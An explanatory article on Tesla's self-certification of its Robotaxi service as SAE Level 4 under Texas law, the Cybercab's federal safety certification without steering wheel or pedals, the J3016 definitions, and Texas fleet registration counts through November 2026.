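# Tesla's self-certification of Robotaxi as SAE Level 4 and the Cybercab's missing steering wheel and pedals

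## The car, the service and the two certifications

The Cybercab is a two-seat electric taxi that the American carmaker Tesla builds in Texas without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Since September 2026 it has carried passengers for Robotaxi, Tesla's driverless ride service, which until then used the Model Y, an SUV with ordinary controls. Tesla has certified the car and the service to two governments, in separate statements that are easy to confuse.

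In May 2026, Tesla certified to the state of Texas, among other things, that its Robotaxi vehicles drive themselves at Level 4 on the scale published by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. A Level 4 system does all the driving within stated conditions and needs no human as backup. Tesla separately certified to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that the Cybercab meets all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). NHTSA writes and enforces these numbered rules, which specify the equipment a vehicle must have and how that equipment must perform.

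The Texas certification therefore covers the driving, while the federal certification covers the vehicle, and neither implies the other. A Model Y with a steering wheel can drive itself at Level 4, and a car that meets every federal rule on brakes and lamps might still have software that drives unsafely. EVMagz found Tesla Robotaxi, LLC listed in the Texas records as an authorized operator, whereas NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opened the agency's audit of the car, names the manufacturer, Tesla, Inc. In both cases, Tesla itself judged whether its product met the requirements.

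### The Cybercab

The most detailed public description of the car is Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), a manual for rescue crews. It describes a gold two-door coupe with large wheel covers, cameras on the front fenders and no side mirrors. The cabin has no glove box, and passengers can open the doors and move the seats from a wide touchscreen in the center. Tesla still refers to a "driver's" side, in quotation marks, and puts the certification label on that side's door pillar.

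The driving system senses the road with cameras alone. When the car went into service, Condon (2026) noted in *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’* that Waymo and Zoox, Alphabet's and Amazon's driverless-taxi companies, also use radar and lidar, a laser-based sensor. Tesla expects its simpler equipment to make the car cheaper to build and run.

The Cybercab prototypes Tesla had been testing in several US cities had steering wheels and pedals, according to The Next Web's *Tesla starts testing its production Cybercab without steering wheel or pedals* (2026). Tesla's rescue manual allows for such cars by describing the Cybercab as "not typically equipped" with these controls. NHTSA also qualified its description, writing that the cars in service lack "permanently attached" manual controls. The agency has since asked Tesla whether it used temporary controls to certify the car, according to Rivers (2026),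 in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. Tesla marked its entire reply confidential, so as of early November the public had no answer.

Production began in the second quarter of 2026 at Gigafactory Texas, Tesla's plant near Austin. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) still listed the Cybercab as in pilot production. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), published on 22 July, listed full production and an installed capacity of more than 125,000 cars a year. Tesla cautions there that installed capacity is not the current rate of production. NHTSA estimated the number of Cybercabs at 1,000 in early September, which is about three days' output for a line running at that capacity. The Miami Herald reported that finished cars sat idle for a time in lots across Texas. At its shareholder meeting on 3 December, Tesla put the number in Texas at more than 1,000, which Modern Robotics' *Tesla's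 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) labels as the company's own figure.

Tesla's long-term goal is much larger, at two million Cybercabs a year with a retail price under $30,000, The Next Web reported in June. In November Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced that the Texas plant would stop making the Cybertruck pickup by mid-2027 to make room for more Cybercabs (Revell, 2026, *Tesla to wind down Cybertruck production at Texas factory next year*). At the December meeting Musk spoke of making one car every ten seconds, but gave no date for reaching that pace. It would come to just over three million cars a year if the line never stopped. Tesla met its price goal in November, when it opened orders to selected buyers at $29,990, plus a compulsory $299 a month for the driving software (Levin, *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*).

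### The Robotaxi service

Tesla's names are easy to confuse because "robotaxi" is also the common word for any driverless taxi. With a capital letter, Robotaxi is Tesla's service, which can use either Model Ys or Cybercabs. The Autopian's *The First Responder’s Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released* credits Tesla's guides with clarifying this. But in the 27 April version of its *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), Tesla still defined a Robotaxi vehicle as a Model Y, since it had no other kind in service.

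According to the plan, a customer books a ride, and a control center that Tesla calls Robotaxi Mission Control coordinates trips and handles charging and maintenance. After a drop-off, the car drives itself to a parking lot or charging station to wait for the next booking. If it has a connection or hardware fault, it flashes its hazard lights rapidly and tries to pull over at the nearest safe place. Tesla staff can talk to the people inside and, when necessary, move the car remotely. As of April, Tesla owned and operated every vehicle in the service.

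Robotaxi started in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the passenger seat of each car. Tesla removed the monitors gradually. On the July earnings call (Tesla, 2026), Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, dated the first fully unsupervised cars to "around the end of last year". Particle's news digest, *Waymo’s Texas Robotaxi Fleet Vastly Outnumbers Tesla’s, DMV Records Show*, gives January 2026. At the end of June 2026, The Next Web still described only some of the Austin cars as running without safety drivers.

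In July Tesla listed seven metropolitan areas for Robotaxi, six of them unsupervised (Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa). In the seventh, the San Francisco Bay Area, the service has the same name, but a human safety driver supervises FSD (Supervised), the driver-assistance system that Tesla also offers to its customers. According to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the shareholder meeting, Robotaxi covered eight cities in Texas and Florida by early December, with Cybercabs operating in Austin and Dallas. Tesla planned to bring the Cybercab to Miami later that month and named Las Vegas and Arizona as next.

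Tesla's fleet has been small for the attention it receives. In the first official count, on 28 May 2026, Tesla had 42 vehicles on the Texas register and Waymo had 577, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). By early September, the monitoring site RobotaxiTracker put Tesla's unsupervised fleet at more than 200 across Texas and Florida. Waymo then had over 4,000 cars in 14 cities.

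### From the unveiling to the federal audit

The order of events matters for what follows, because the Texas certification came more than three months before any Cybercab entered commercial service.

- October 2024: Tesla unveiled the Cybercab.
- 28 May 2026: Texas began to enforce its rule that every company operating automated vehicles commercially must hold a state authorization, which the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* page describes (the DMV is the Department of Motor Vehicles). Tesla's authorization appeared in the state's records the same day.
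- Late June 2026: Tesla released the Cybercab rescue manual, which bears the date 8 June. A few weeks earlier the US Environmental Protection Agency had issued the car a certificate of conformity, according to Teslarati's *Tesla sends production Cybercab with no steering wheel, pedals to on-road testing*. That certificate is separate from both of Tesla's own certifications.
- 30 June 2026: The Next Web reported that production Cybercabs, with no wheel or pedals, were driving on public roads in Austin. A safety monitor rode in the right-hand seat.
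- 22 July 2026: Tesla announced that it had begun giving employees rides in Cybercabs on the grounds of the Texas plant. On the earnings call Elluswamy added that it had set its production targets for the car to match the expected growth in unsupervised miles.
- 3 September 2026: Cybercabs entered commercial service in Austin. Condon wrote of dozens of cars, NHTSA of "a small number". On the same day NHTSA opened its audit of the federal certification.

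### Where the claimed link comes from

One version of the story, based on wording from the news site Teslarati, treats the missing controls as a consequence of the Level 4 certification. In its report on the Austin tests, Teslarati wrote that the lack of a steering wheel and pedals "aligns with Tesla's self-certification of Robotaxi as Level 4 SAE". This was the reporter's own comment. According to the report, Tesla confirmed that the tests had begun and shared video of them, but the report quotes nobody at the company on how the certification relates to the missing controls.

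"Aligns with" is a weak phrase because it means only that the two facts are consistent, which they are, and leaves open whether either one explains or permits the other. The report is also unreliable on details. Teslarati described the software as driving around Austin with nobody in the car supervising it, whereas The Next Web said a human monitor sat in the passenger seat.

Tesla North's *Tesla Just Certified Its Robotaxi as Level 4 Autonomous* (2026), published on the day of the Texas authorization, noted that the certification coincided with a rise in Cybercab production. It also reported that the certification applied only to Tesla's commercial fleet, and that FSD (Supervised) in customers' cars remains a Level 2 system that a human must watch.

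Tesla came closest to making the claim in its rescue manual, where one sentence describes the Cybercab as "an SAE level 4, two-seat autonomous vehicle" and adds that it typically has no wheel or pedals. But Tesla joined the two descriptions only with "and". It was telling firefighters how to recognize the car, and it gave no reason for the design. It gave none in its July statements either. In the quarterly update, Tesla called the Cybercab a purpose-built vehicle and the intended "workhorse" of the Robotaxi fleet, without mentioning SAE levels. Musk did not mention Level 4 in his opening remarks on the earnings call, nor did Elluswamy in his account of Robotaxi. The link should therefore be attributed to Teslarati, not Tesla.

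There are also good reasons to think the claim is wrong if it means that Level 4 status accounts for the missing controls. Tesla was using the label for cars with steering wheels well before the Cybercab joined them. In the April plan, Tesla stated that Robotaxi, then a fleet of Model Ys, had an SAE Level 4 automated driving system, and explained how a police officer or firefighter could get access to the controls and drive the car away. An earlier edition, version 1.2 of Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*, contains the same statement about Level 4. The 42 vehicles in the May filing with Texas were also Model Ys, the Miami Herald reported. Texas defines an automated vehicle by what its driving system can do, with no condition about a steering wheel or pedals.

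Elluswamy told investors in July that the software models that drive the Model Y would also work on the Cybercab. If one system can drive both cars, whether a car has a steering wheel must depend on how Tesla designed the vehicle, not on the system's SAE level.

The Cybercab needs something like Level 4 automation because nobody aboard can steer it if the system fails. A Level 2 system would not work, since it depends on a human who watches the road and takes over. But Level 4 does not require removing the controls, and a Texas certification cannot make their removal lawful under federal standards. NHTSA stressed in its announcement of the audit that the existing standards remain in force while it rewrites several of them for automated vehicles.

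The federal certification has also been confused with an exemption. The summary in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026) describes Tesla as insisting that the car is "exempt" from the federal rules on manual controls. In federal vehicle law, an exemption is a permission NHTSA grants to a manufacturer whose vehicles do not meet a standard. Tesla told the agency that the Cybercab complies with every standard that applies to it, and NHTSA's audit will consider how far that statement rests on Tesla's own decisions that certain standards do not apply.

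## What SAE Level 4 asserts

Tesla's claim relies on the definition of Level 4 in SAE International's J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE first issued the document in 2014 and prepared the 2021 edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), by how a human and a machine divide the work of driving. It sets no requirements, so a system cannot pass or fail it.

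### The driving task and the fallback

SAE uses the term "dynamic driving task" for everything a driver does in real time in traffic. This includes steering, speeding up and braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning maneuvers, and signaling to others with lights, horn or gestures. It excludes choosing the destination, so a Cybercab passenger who changes the destination in the phone app, as Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes, is not driving.

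The fallback is the response when a failure prevents the vehicle from driving as before, or when the vehicle is leaving the conditions its makers designed it for. Those conditions, called the operational design domain, can include places, hours, weather, speeds and types of road. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle designed to drive only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A brief change, such as a short stretch of faded lane lines, need not count as leaving the domain if the system can compensate for it.

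A human who performs the fallback may take over and keep driving, while a system that performs it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. This is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate abilities because a system can have the first without the second. Level 3 requires the system only to drive, and Level 4 requires it to perform the fallback as well.

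| Level | Who does the driving task | Who performs the fallback | Where the feature works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The human, while the system steers and controls speed | The human | Within its design domain |
| 3 | The system | A human who must respond when the system asks | Within its design domain |
| 4 | The system | The system | Within its design domain |
| 5 | The system | The system | Wherever a human could reasonably drive |

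At Level 2, the human must watch the road throughout and be ready to act without warning. From Level 3 upward, SAE calls the system an automated driving system (ADS) because it does the whole driving task while engaged. The human in a Level 3 car may stop watching the road but must stay ready for a request to intervene, and the system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after making one. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to intervene, and SAE classifies a person in the driver's seat as a passenger while the feature is engaged.

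A car that can stop safely without a human only some of the time does not qualify as Level 4. Brooke and Visnic (2021), in *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation*, interviewed Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016. Wendling described a car that can pull onto the shoulder after a failure, but then has a failure on a bridge with no shoulder. If the car needs a human there, it is Level 3, even if it can stop safely on its own elsewhere. Wendling also rejected the marketing term "Level 2-plus". A car that does all the driving "except sometimes it screws up", so that someone must keep paying attention, has no ADS.

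### A level that the manufacturer assigns

The table shows the roles that the designers intended, which may differ from what people and machines do on the road. SAE International gives the example of a driver who uses adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, and stops watching the road. That person is still the driver, but is neglecting the job. Likewise, a Level 4 system that fails to stop when it should still has the role of driving, but has performed it badly.

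The manufacturer therefore assigns the level, based on what it knows about its own design. An observer cannot determine the level by watching the car, because a system that sometimes needs human help can complete a trip without it. SAE does not inspect vehicles or certify their levels. It says that use of its documents is voluntary and that the user is responsible for any particular use. It also does not specify a crash rate for any level, so a Level 4 car may drive better or worse than a human or a well-supervised Level 2 car.

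SAE levels also apply to individual features, not cars. One car can have a Level 2 feature for the highway and a Level 4 feature for parking, and the level it operates at depends on which feature is engaged.

When Tesla calls Robotaxi Level 4, it asserts that within stated conditions the system does all the driving, handles its own failures, and relies on no human to catch its mistakes. That claim would be false if Tesla's engineers had designed the system around a human who watches and corrects it, or if some failures within those conditions left it unable to reach a safe stop without human help. Wendling thought that a company that promised Level 3 and delivered Level 2 would face serious liability. But the evidence that would expose a false label is mostly in design documents and internal test results, which outsiders seldom see.

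In May 2025, with the Austin launch imminent, Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had not specified which SAE level its cars would use. NHTSA wanted to know whether they would be Level 2 or Level 3, according to InsideEVs. Tesla had settled on Level 4 by 21 August 2025, the date on an earlier edition of its plan for first responders, when its Austin cars still carried safety monitors.

### What Tesla tells rescue crews

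Texas requires every commercial operator of automated vehicles to file an interaction plan for police, fire and ambulance crews (TxDMV, *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet*, 2026). Tesla's plans are the fullest public account of what it means by Level 4, and its Cybercab rescue manual refers readers to the interaction plan for details of the car's autonomy. The April 2026 plan covers the Model Y. The Autopian quoted long passages from the Cybercab version, and most of them closely match the Model Y text. One difference is that a Cybercab may drive around its area of operation between bookings, while a Model Y goes to a parking lot or charger.

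In the Model Y plan, Tesla writes that the vehicle "is designed to be capable of performing the entire dynamic driving task" without human input. The wording is SAE's, but it would also fit a Level 3 car, since both levels do all the driving. The claim amounts to Level 4 because Tesla also describes how the car tries to pull over after a connection or hardware fault, for both the Model Y and the Cybercab. Tesla's staff can't help a car that has lost its connection, so it has to pull over on its own.

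Tesla lists the Model Y's operating conditions as all public roads, from freeways to rural roads, along with parking garages, charging stations and car washes, at any hour and in light or moderate rain, fog and snow. It excludes off-road driving and extreme weather, which it defines as flooding, heavy rain, snowy or icy roads and hurricane-strength winds. Weather is the main limit in this general description. SAE's definition of Level 4 does not require a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map, although The Autopian explained the level as full autonomy within one. Geofences are common, and Robotaxi customers can only choose destinations inside the service area in the app.

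Tesla's weather limit is imprecise. The operational design domain includes moderate snow but excludes snowy roads, and Tesla gives no threshold for rainfall, visibility or grip. A person or the software therefore has to judge when a car has left the domain. Robotaxi takes no new bookings when Tesla expects extreme weather. A car that meets such weather unexpectedly should pull over, park and notify Tesla's support staff, who can then recover the car and its passengers. This fits Level 4 well because the system stops the car before the staff arrive.

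Much of the plan concerns emergencies. Tesla designed the Model Y to detect sirens and flashing lights, to yield to emergency vehicles, and to pull over when one follows it with lights and sirens on. It should also obey clear hand signals from first responders and follow paths marked by cones. A fire department can phone Tesla to close an area to Robotaxi, which keeps the cars about 1,000 feet from the location for roughly an hour unless the caller asks for longer. After a collision, the car should stop, park, switch off its autonomous mode, unlock the doors and open a voice line to Tesla. Autonomous mode stays off until a Tesla employee reviews the incident.

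The Autopian welcomed the Cybercab's ability to pull off the road, and contrasted it with Level 2 systems that stop in an active lane after a fault. But the passage it quoted describes how the car responds to a police vehicle behind it, which is part of ordinary driving. Tesla addresses the fallback in the sentence on connection and hardware faults, where it promises only that the car "attempts" to pull over.

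### Hard cases

Whether the early Austin cars were at Level 4 depends on the role of the employee in the passenger seat. In one of SAE's examples, a person in the back seat parks a car by holding down a button on the key fob, and lets go when a dog walks into the car's path. SAE counts that person as a driver and the feature as Level 2, because the system relies on a human to notice the dog. If Tesla's software relied on the employee to notice what it missed, the car was at Level 2. If Tesla had built the software to drive without help, and added the employee as a precaution while the company gathered evidence, Level 4 was the correct label. There is less doubt about the Bay Area cars, which have a Level 2 system that the safety driver must supervise.

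Removing the employee means nobody in the car is acting as its backup, but someone elsewhere still could be. SAE International recognizes a remote fallback-ready user, a person outside the car who stands by to take over from a Level 3 system. A human could even drive an empty car remotely with no automation at all. Still, an empty Model Y in traffic is better evidence of Tesla's confidence than a label in a document, because the company has given up a safeguard and would bear the consequences of being wrong.

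Tesla describes Robotaxi as using its Full Self-Driving technology, but the owners' version, FSD (Supervised), is Level 2. The two can have different levels even if they share most of their code, because a level describes who is responsible for what, and Tesla tells owners to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla may have good reasons for the difference, such as the conditions in which it has tested each version or the staff who support its own fleet. Robotaxi's Level 4 label does not apply to owners' cars, so an owner who falls asleep while FSD (Supervised) drives home without incident is still the driver for the whole trip.

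Staff outside the vehicle can also affect its SAE level, depending on what they do. SAE defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The vehicle still does all the driving. If a car stops for a large object in its lane, an assistant might look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag, and tell the car to proceed. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, and SAE does not count this as automation. Other bodies make the same distinction. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium for automated-vehicle safety, describes remote assistance as guidance "without direct control of the vehicle". DGITM (2024), a French transport ministry document, explains that the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles forbid the remote operator to drive.

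In the interview with Brooke and Visnic, Wendling applied the distinction to a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. The car is Level 4 if someone in the operations center sends it instructions and it makes the maneuver itself, but Level 3 if that person steers it around with a joystick.

Taken as a general rule, this is stricter than SAE's definitions, which allow a Level 4 vehicle to accept a remote driver for the fallback if the system could have managed without one. In another example, a Level 4 delivery vehicle on a campus fails and parks itself at the roadside, and a remote driver then takes it back to its yard. The vehicle remains Level 4 because it reached safety before anyone took control. The two views are consistent if the test is whether the human is doing the system's work. Getting past a double-parked car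 is ordinary city driving, so a system that needs someone else to do it is not performing the whole driving task in its domain.

Tesla's staff do move cars remotely. In the Model Y plan, a car that has pulled over for the police stays there until an employee moves it or switches its autonomous mode back on. The advice for a stuck Cybercab is also to let Tesla move it, according to Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla's Cybercabs*. "Move" might mean steering the car or sending it a path to follow. In both situations the car has already stopped, as the campus vehicle had, so even live steering would be compatible with Level 4. This reasoning would not apply if staff regularly steered cars through traffic that the software could not handle.

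A car that stops in a live lane does not necessarily fail to meet Level 4. SAE accepts that a minimal risk condition may be a stop in the vehicle's current path, depending on the type of failure and the circumstances. Moving out of traffic first is often better, as a freeway system does in one of SAE's examples, but the definition does not require it. If a failure disables the driving system, a separate function of the vehicle may bring it to a controlled stop where it is. Tesla has built at least one in-lane stop into the Cybercab. A passenger in immediate danger can pull the door lever all the way up, and the car will end the trip and stop in its lane as soon as it safely can, although at highway speed it may pull over instead.

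Clearing a stopped robotaxi from the road depends more on whether it has manual controls than on its SAE level. Tesla's rescue manual gives the example of a Cybercab that stops at an intersection and does not set off again. A uniformed officer can show a badge to the camera on the door pillar and ask Tesla to help clear the road. Failing that, people can push the car a short distance if it has low-voltage power, but the parking brake comes on above 5 mph, and they may have to turn the front tires by hand. If the car were a Model Y, the officer could drive it away once Tesla had granted access. Both cars would have met the definition of Level 4 when they stopped, but the Cybercab might block the intersection for longer.

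### From missing controls to Level 4

The cases above show how much follows from the absence of a steering wheel and pedals. The argument that a vehicle without these controls is Level 4 has four premises.

1. No occupant of a Cybercab can drive it.
2. Someone or something must do the driving, and must respond when driving cannot continue.
3. No remote human has either job during a trip.
4. The system works only within stated conditions.

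If all four premises are true, the system has to do the driving and the fallback within a limited domain, which is Level 4. Without the fourth premise, the system could also be Level 5. The second premise is hard to dispute, and Tesla's exclusion of extreme weather supports the fourth.

The first premise needs a qualification. In September 2026 two riders posted videos of a hidden mode on the Cybercab's touchscreen, with a virtual joystick and buttons to stop the car and sound the horn. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* reported that neither rider could move the car with it. The Cybercab manual, as quoted by Gizmodo, mentions moving an operable car with "onboard vehicle controls", which may mean the joystick. Anyone who did move the car this way in traffic would be its driver in SAE's terms, because SAE defines a driver by what the person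 does, not by the device they use. So it is too strong to say that nobody inside a Cybercab could ever drive it, but the premise holds for a passenger on a normal trip, who has no working access to the joystick.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which the cabin's design does not support. A car without a steering wheel could have a Level 3 system with a remote human on standby, or it could have no automation and be driven remotely. Ruling these out requires knowing how Tesla's staff work, and the public depends largely on Tesla for that information. The missing controls show that the backup is not a person in the car, but they do not establish Tesla's claim that the backup is the system itself.

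Even if every premise is true, the conclusion concerns only what Tesla must offer. However well or poorly its software works, a company that carries the public in a car no passenger can drive, with no remote driver in reserve, has to present the system as Level 4 or 5, because no lower level describes that arrangement.

Level 4 makes it feasible to leave out the steering wheel and pedals, and may give designers a reason to, but does not require it. Wendling considered a vehicle built only for an ADS unlikely to have these controls, but that describes what manufacturers tend to choose. Wendling also gave the example of an ordinary car with a Level 4 valet feature, which parks the car and brings it back, while the owner drives the rest of the trip. SAE lets designers decide whether a human can take over from a Level 4 system. They may prevent it to reduce the risk of a crash, for instance because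 an inattentive passenger might grab the wheel at the wrong moment.

Tesla says it fitted some Cybercabs with a steering wheel and pedals to test and validate safety systems. A driving feature has the same SAE level on these cars as on Cybercabs without those controls, provided the division of roles is the same.

News reports often blur the difference between a vehicle's level of automation and its cabin design. Fortune, for example, described the scale as running from cars that need constant supervision to "vehicles with no steering wheels", which could lead readers to see the Cybercab's bare dashboard as proof of advanced software. Leaving out the wheel doesn't make software errors less likely, and it prevents passengers from correcting them.

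## What Tesla certified to Texas

Tesla made its Texas certification under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, a 2025 law that passed the Senate by 30 votes to 1 and the House by 96 to 42. The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 28 May 2026, 90 days after the state's detailed rules came into force. Until then, Texas required only cameras, insurance and the ability to follow traffic laws (Insurance Journal, 2026). Owners could choose whether to report a vehicle as automated, so the state had no full count of driverless cars.

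### Who needs an authorization

A company must hold an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) to carry passengers or goods commercially in an automated vehicle with no human driver. A human driver is a person in the vehicle who controls at least part of the driving. The legislature defined an automated vehicle as one whose driving system is capable of Level 4 or Level 5, with the criteria for both levels taken from the April 2021 edition of SAE's J3016.

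Someone who steers the car from an office does not count as a human driver under this definition. The City of Austin raised this case while TxDMV was writing its rules, and the department confirmed the point in *Adoption of New Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025). But the application has no question about remote staff, so an authorization doesn't show how often, if ever, Tesla's employees drive its cars remotely.

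Austin also asked whether a company needs an authorization to test and map before it opens a service. The department replied that it depends on the facts. Production Cybercabs were driving on Austin's roads by the end of June 2026, about two months before Tesla added any to its state list. The law seems to allow this if the cars carried no passengers or goods for a business.

In Texas, a Level 4 vehicle needs no licensed human driver while its driving system is engaged. This applies to both a Cybercab and a Model Y with an empty driver's seat. The legislature also exempted automated vehicles from the rule that ride-hailing cars have four doors, which removed one obstacle for the two-door Cybercab, but it included no similar provision on steering wheels or pedals.

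### What the applicant signs

An applicant must submit a written statement that each of its automated vehicles meets six conditions:

1. It can operate in compliance with Texas traffic and motor vehicle laws.
2. It has a recording device that the manufacturer installed.
3. Its driving system complies with federal law, including the FMVSS.
4. It can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails and can no longer drive.
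5. It has a Texas title and registration.
6. It has the liability insurance that the law requires for its type and use.

By definition, an "automated motor vehicle" is capable of Level 4 or 5, so a company that signs a statement about its automated motor vehicles asserts that capability, even though Level 4 is not on the list. The common report that Tesla "self-certified as Level 4" is therefore a fair reading of what it signed, but the state's rules did not require Tesla to specify Level 4 or Level 5. Austin recommended that applicants disclose the SAE level, and TxDMV answered that it had no authority to require this.

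The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026) contrasted the filing with Tesla's earlier Level 2 classification of its vehicles, but Tesla had already switched to Level 4 in its August 2025 plan for first responders.

Several of the six statements are weaker than they seem. When TxDMV (2026) announced the application system, it wrote that applicants certify that each vehicle "complies" with traffic laws. The law requires only that the vehicle be capable of complying, so running one red light would not make the statement false. ABC13's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* described the device required by the second condition as an on-board camera. TxDMV's information sheet for police, *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), describes it as a device from which investigators can retrieve information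 after a collision. A crash-data recorder would also fit that description.

The third condition links the Texas certification to the federal one, but Texas relies on the applicant's word. For the Cybercab, Tesla has assured the state of something that NHTSA is still auditing.

The fourth, read alone, is weaker than Level 4 because the legislature's definition of a minimal risk condition allows "a person or an automated driving system" to bring the vehicle to a stop. A car that only a remote employee could stop might satisfy that wording, but it would not be an automated vehicle under the act, because at Level 4 the system has to stop the vehicle by itself.

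The applicant must also certify that it has given a first-responder plan to the Texas Department of Public Safety. The plan must explain how to reach a support specialist who is available whenever the vehicle is operating, how to move and tow the vehicle, and how to tell whether the driving system is engaged. Austin wanted companies to train local crews before deployment, and Dallas wanted a standard for the plans. TxDMV rejected both requests because the power to make rules about the plans belongs to the state's Public Safety Commission.

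### From application to approval

Companies submit little evidence with these statements. A company gives its contact details and the identification number, year, make and model of each vehicle. It files no test results, crash records, safety analysis or description of the roads and weather its system can handle. Dallas asked TxDMV to require crash histories, but the department concluded that the act did not allow it to do so.

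The department checks that the application is complete and meets the rules. If so, the law says the department "shall approve" it, so the department cannot refuse a company just because its software seems unready. The state can check a vehicle's title and registration against its own records, but it has no such records for checking claims about what the software can do.

The act sets no waiting period and no deadline for the decision. The department announced the application system on 21 April 2026, and Tesla's authorization appeared on 28 May, so Tesla probably waited no more than about five weeks. Authorization is free and does not expire.

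Once authorized, a company must report material changes within 30 days. Adding a vehicle counts as a material change, and the company must sign its statements in updates as well as in the first application. Tesla could therefore add the Cybercab to its existing authorization without seeking a new one. Austin had asked that operators also report whenever they remove the human controls from their vehicles, expand the conditions in which the vehicles drive or change their speed capabilities. The department concluded that the act doesn't let it require such reports unless the change affects something the company has already stated or the first-responder plan. Tesla had to give the state the same four vehicle details for cars without a steering wheel as it had for Model Ys.

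### Suspension, appeal and penalties

TxDMV can suspend, revoke or cancel an authorization immediately if the company fails to update its documents or to supply current ones on request. The company normally has five days to answer a request. The department must promptly lift the sanction once it receives the documents.

Action against a dangerous vehicle takes longer. The department must first determine that the vehicle is not in safe operational condition and that its operation endangers the public, meaning that it has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury. The steps that follow are:

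1. The department sends a notice with its evidence and gives the company a reasonable period to correct the problem.
2. If the company certifies that it has corrected the problem, and explains how, the matter ends there. Otherwise the department issues a decision to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict.
3. The company has 10 days to ask for a review, and the department has another 10 to complete it. The sanction takes effect only when the decision is final.
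4. The company then has 10 days to request a hearing before the State Office of Administrative Hearings, which must hold it within 60 days of the final decision. If the office misses that date, the company gets its authorization back automatically. The company can also go to court.

A vehicle that the department considers dangerous could therefore keep its authorization through the correction period and for up to 20 days after the decision. The remedy also relies heavily on the company's own certificate, as the application did. TxDMV reads the act as letting it regulate individual vehicles rather than a whole fleet, an approach poorly suited to a software fault shared by a thousand cars.

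TxDMV relies on others to report problems. It opened an online complaint form for the public, which its *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced on 2 June. But the department warns that it is unlikely to act on cases less severe than a serious injury. State and local police handle ordinary traffic violations and send any ticket to the authorization holder.

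Running a commercial driverless service without an authorization is a Class B misdemeanor, and each day is a separate offense. The act sets no penalty for a false statement in an application, though Texas may be able to use its general laws against false statements to the government. If a claim of Level 4 were false, the car would also not be an automated vehicle under the act, so the provision that excuses it from having a licensed driver would not apply.

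### Tesla's vehicles in the state records

The May count listed 42 Model Ys for Tesla and 577 vehicles for Waymo. It also covered smaller companies, with 317 vehicles for Avride, 47 for Nuro and 35 for Zoox (Quartz, 2026).

Tesla added Cybercabs to the list shortly before their public launch. The list included 45 by 1 September, according to 车圈内参's *特斯拉将Cybercab纳入Robotaxi运营体系，登记45辆* (2026), a Chinese motoring report. Tesla then added cars in large batches, including 200 Cybercabs on 17 November and 285 on 26 November.

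| Date in 2026 | Tesla Cybercabs | Tesla Model Ys | Tesla total | Waymo total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 0 | 42 | 42 | 577 |
| 1 September | 45 | about 269 | about 314 | not reported |
| 17 November | 773 | 734 | 1,507 | 1,321 |
| 26 November | 1,107 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The mid-November figures come from *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site IT之家. It reported that Tesla first overtook Waymo in Texas on 10 November, fell behind again, and regained the lead with the batch of 17 November. The latest Cybercab count comes from the same site's *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录* (2026).

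These are counts of cars that Tesla may use, and fewer carry passengers. The gap was small in May, when InsideEVs compared the 42 listed cars with the 39 unsupervised ones that RobotaxiTracker had found in Texas. It had widened by late November, when riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 listed Cybercabs (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Riders will miss some cars, but Tesla's own figures also suggest a gap. In October Tesla said more than 300 Cybercabs were operating in Austin, and by the end of that month it had 573 on the list.

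Tesla adds and deletes the entries itself, and the records do not show where a car operates. Many of the November additions were probably meant for Dallas, where Tesla opened its Cybercab service later that month. The list can also omit new vehicles, because a company has up to 30 days to report them.

### The contrast with California

California grants the same permission in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. Companies report to the state on their testing. The California Public Utilities Commission must also approve a driverless passenger service.

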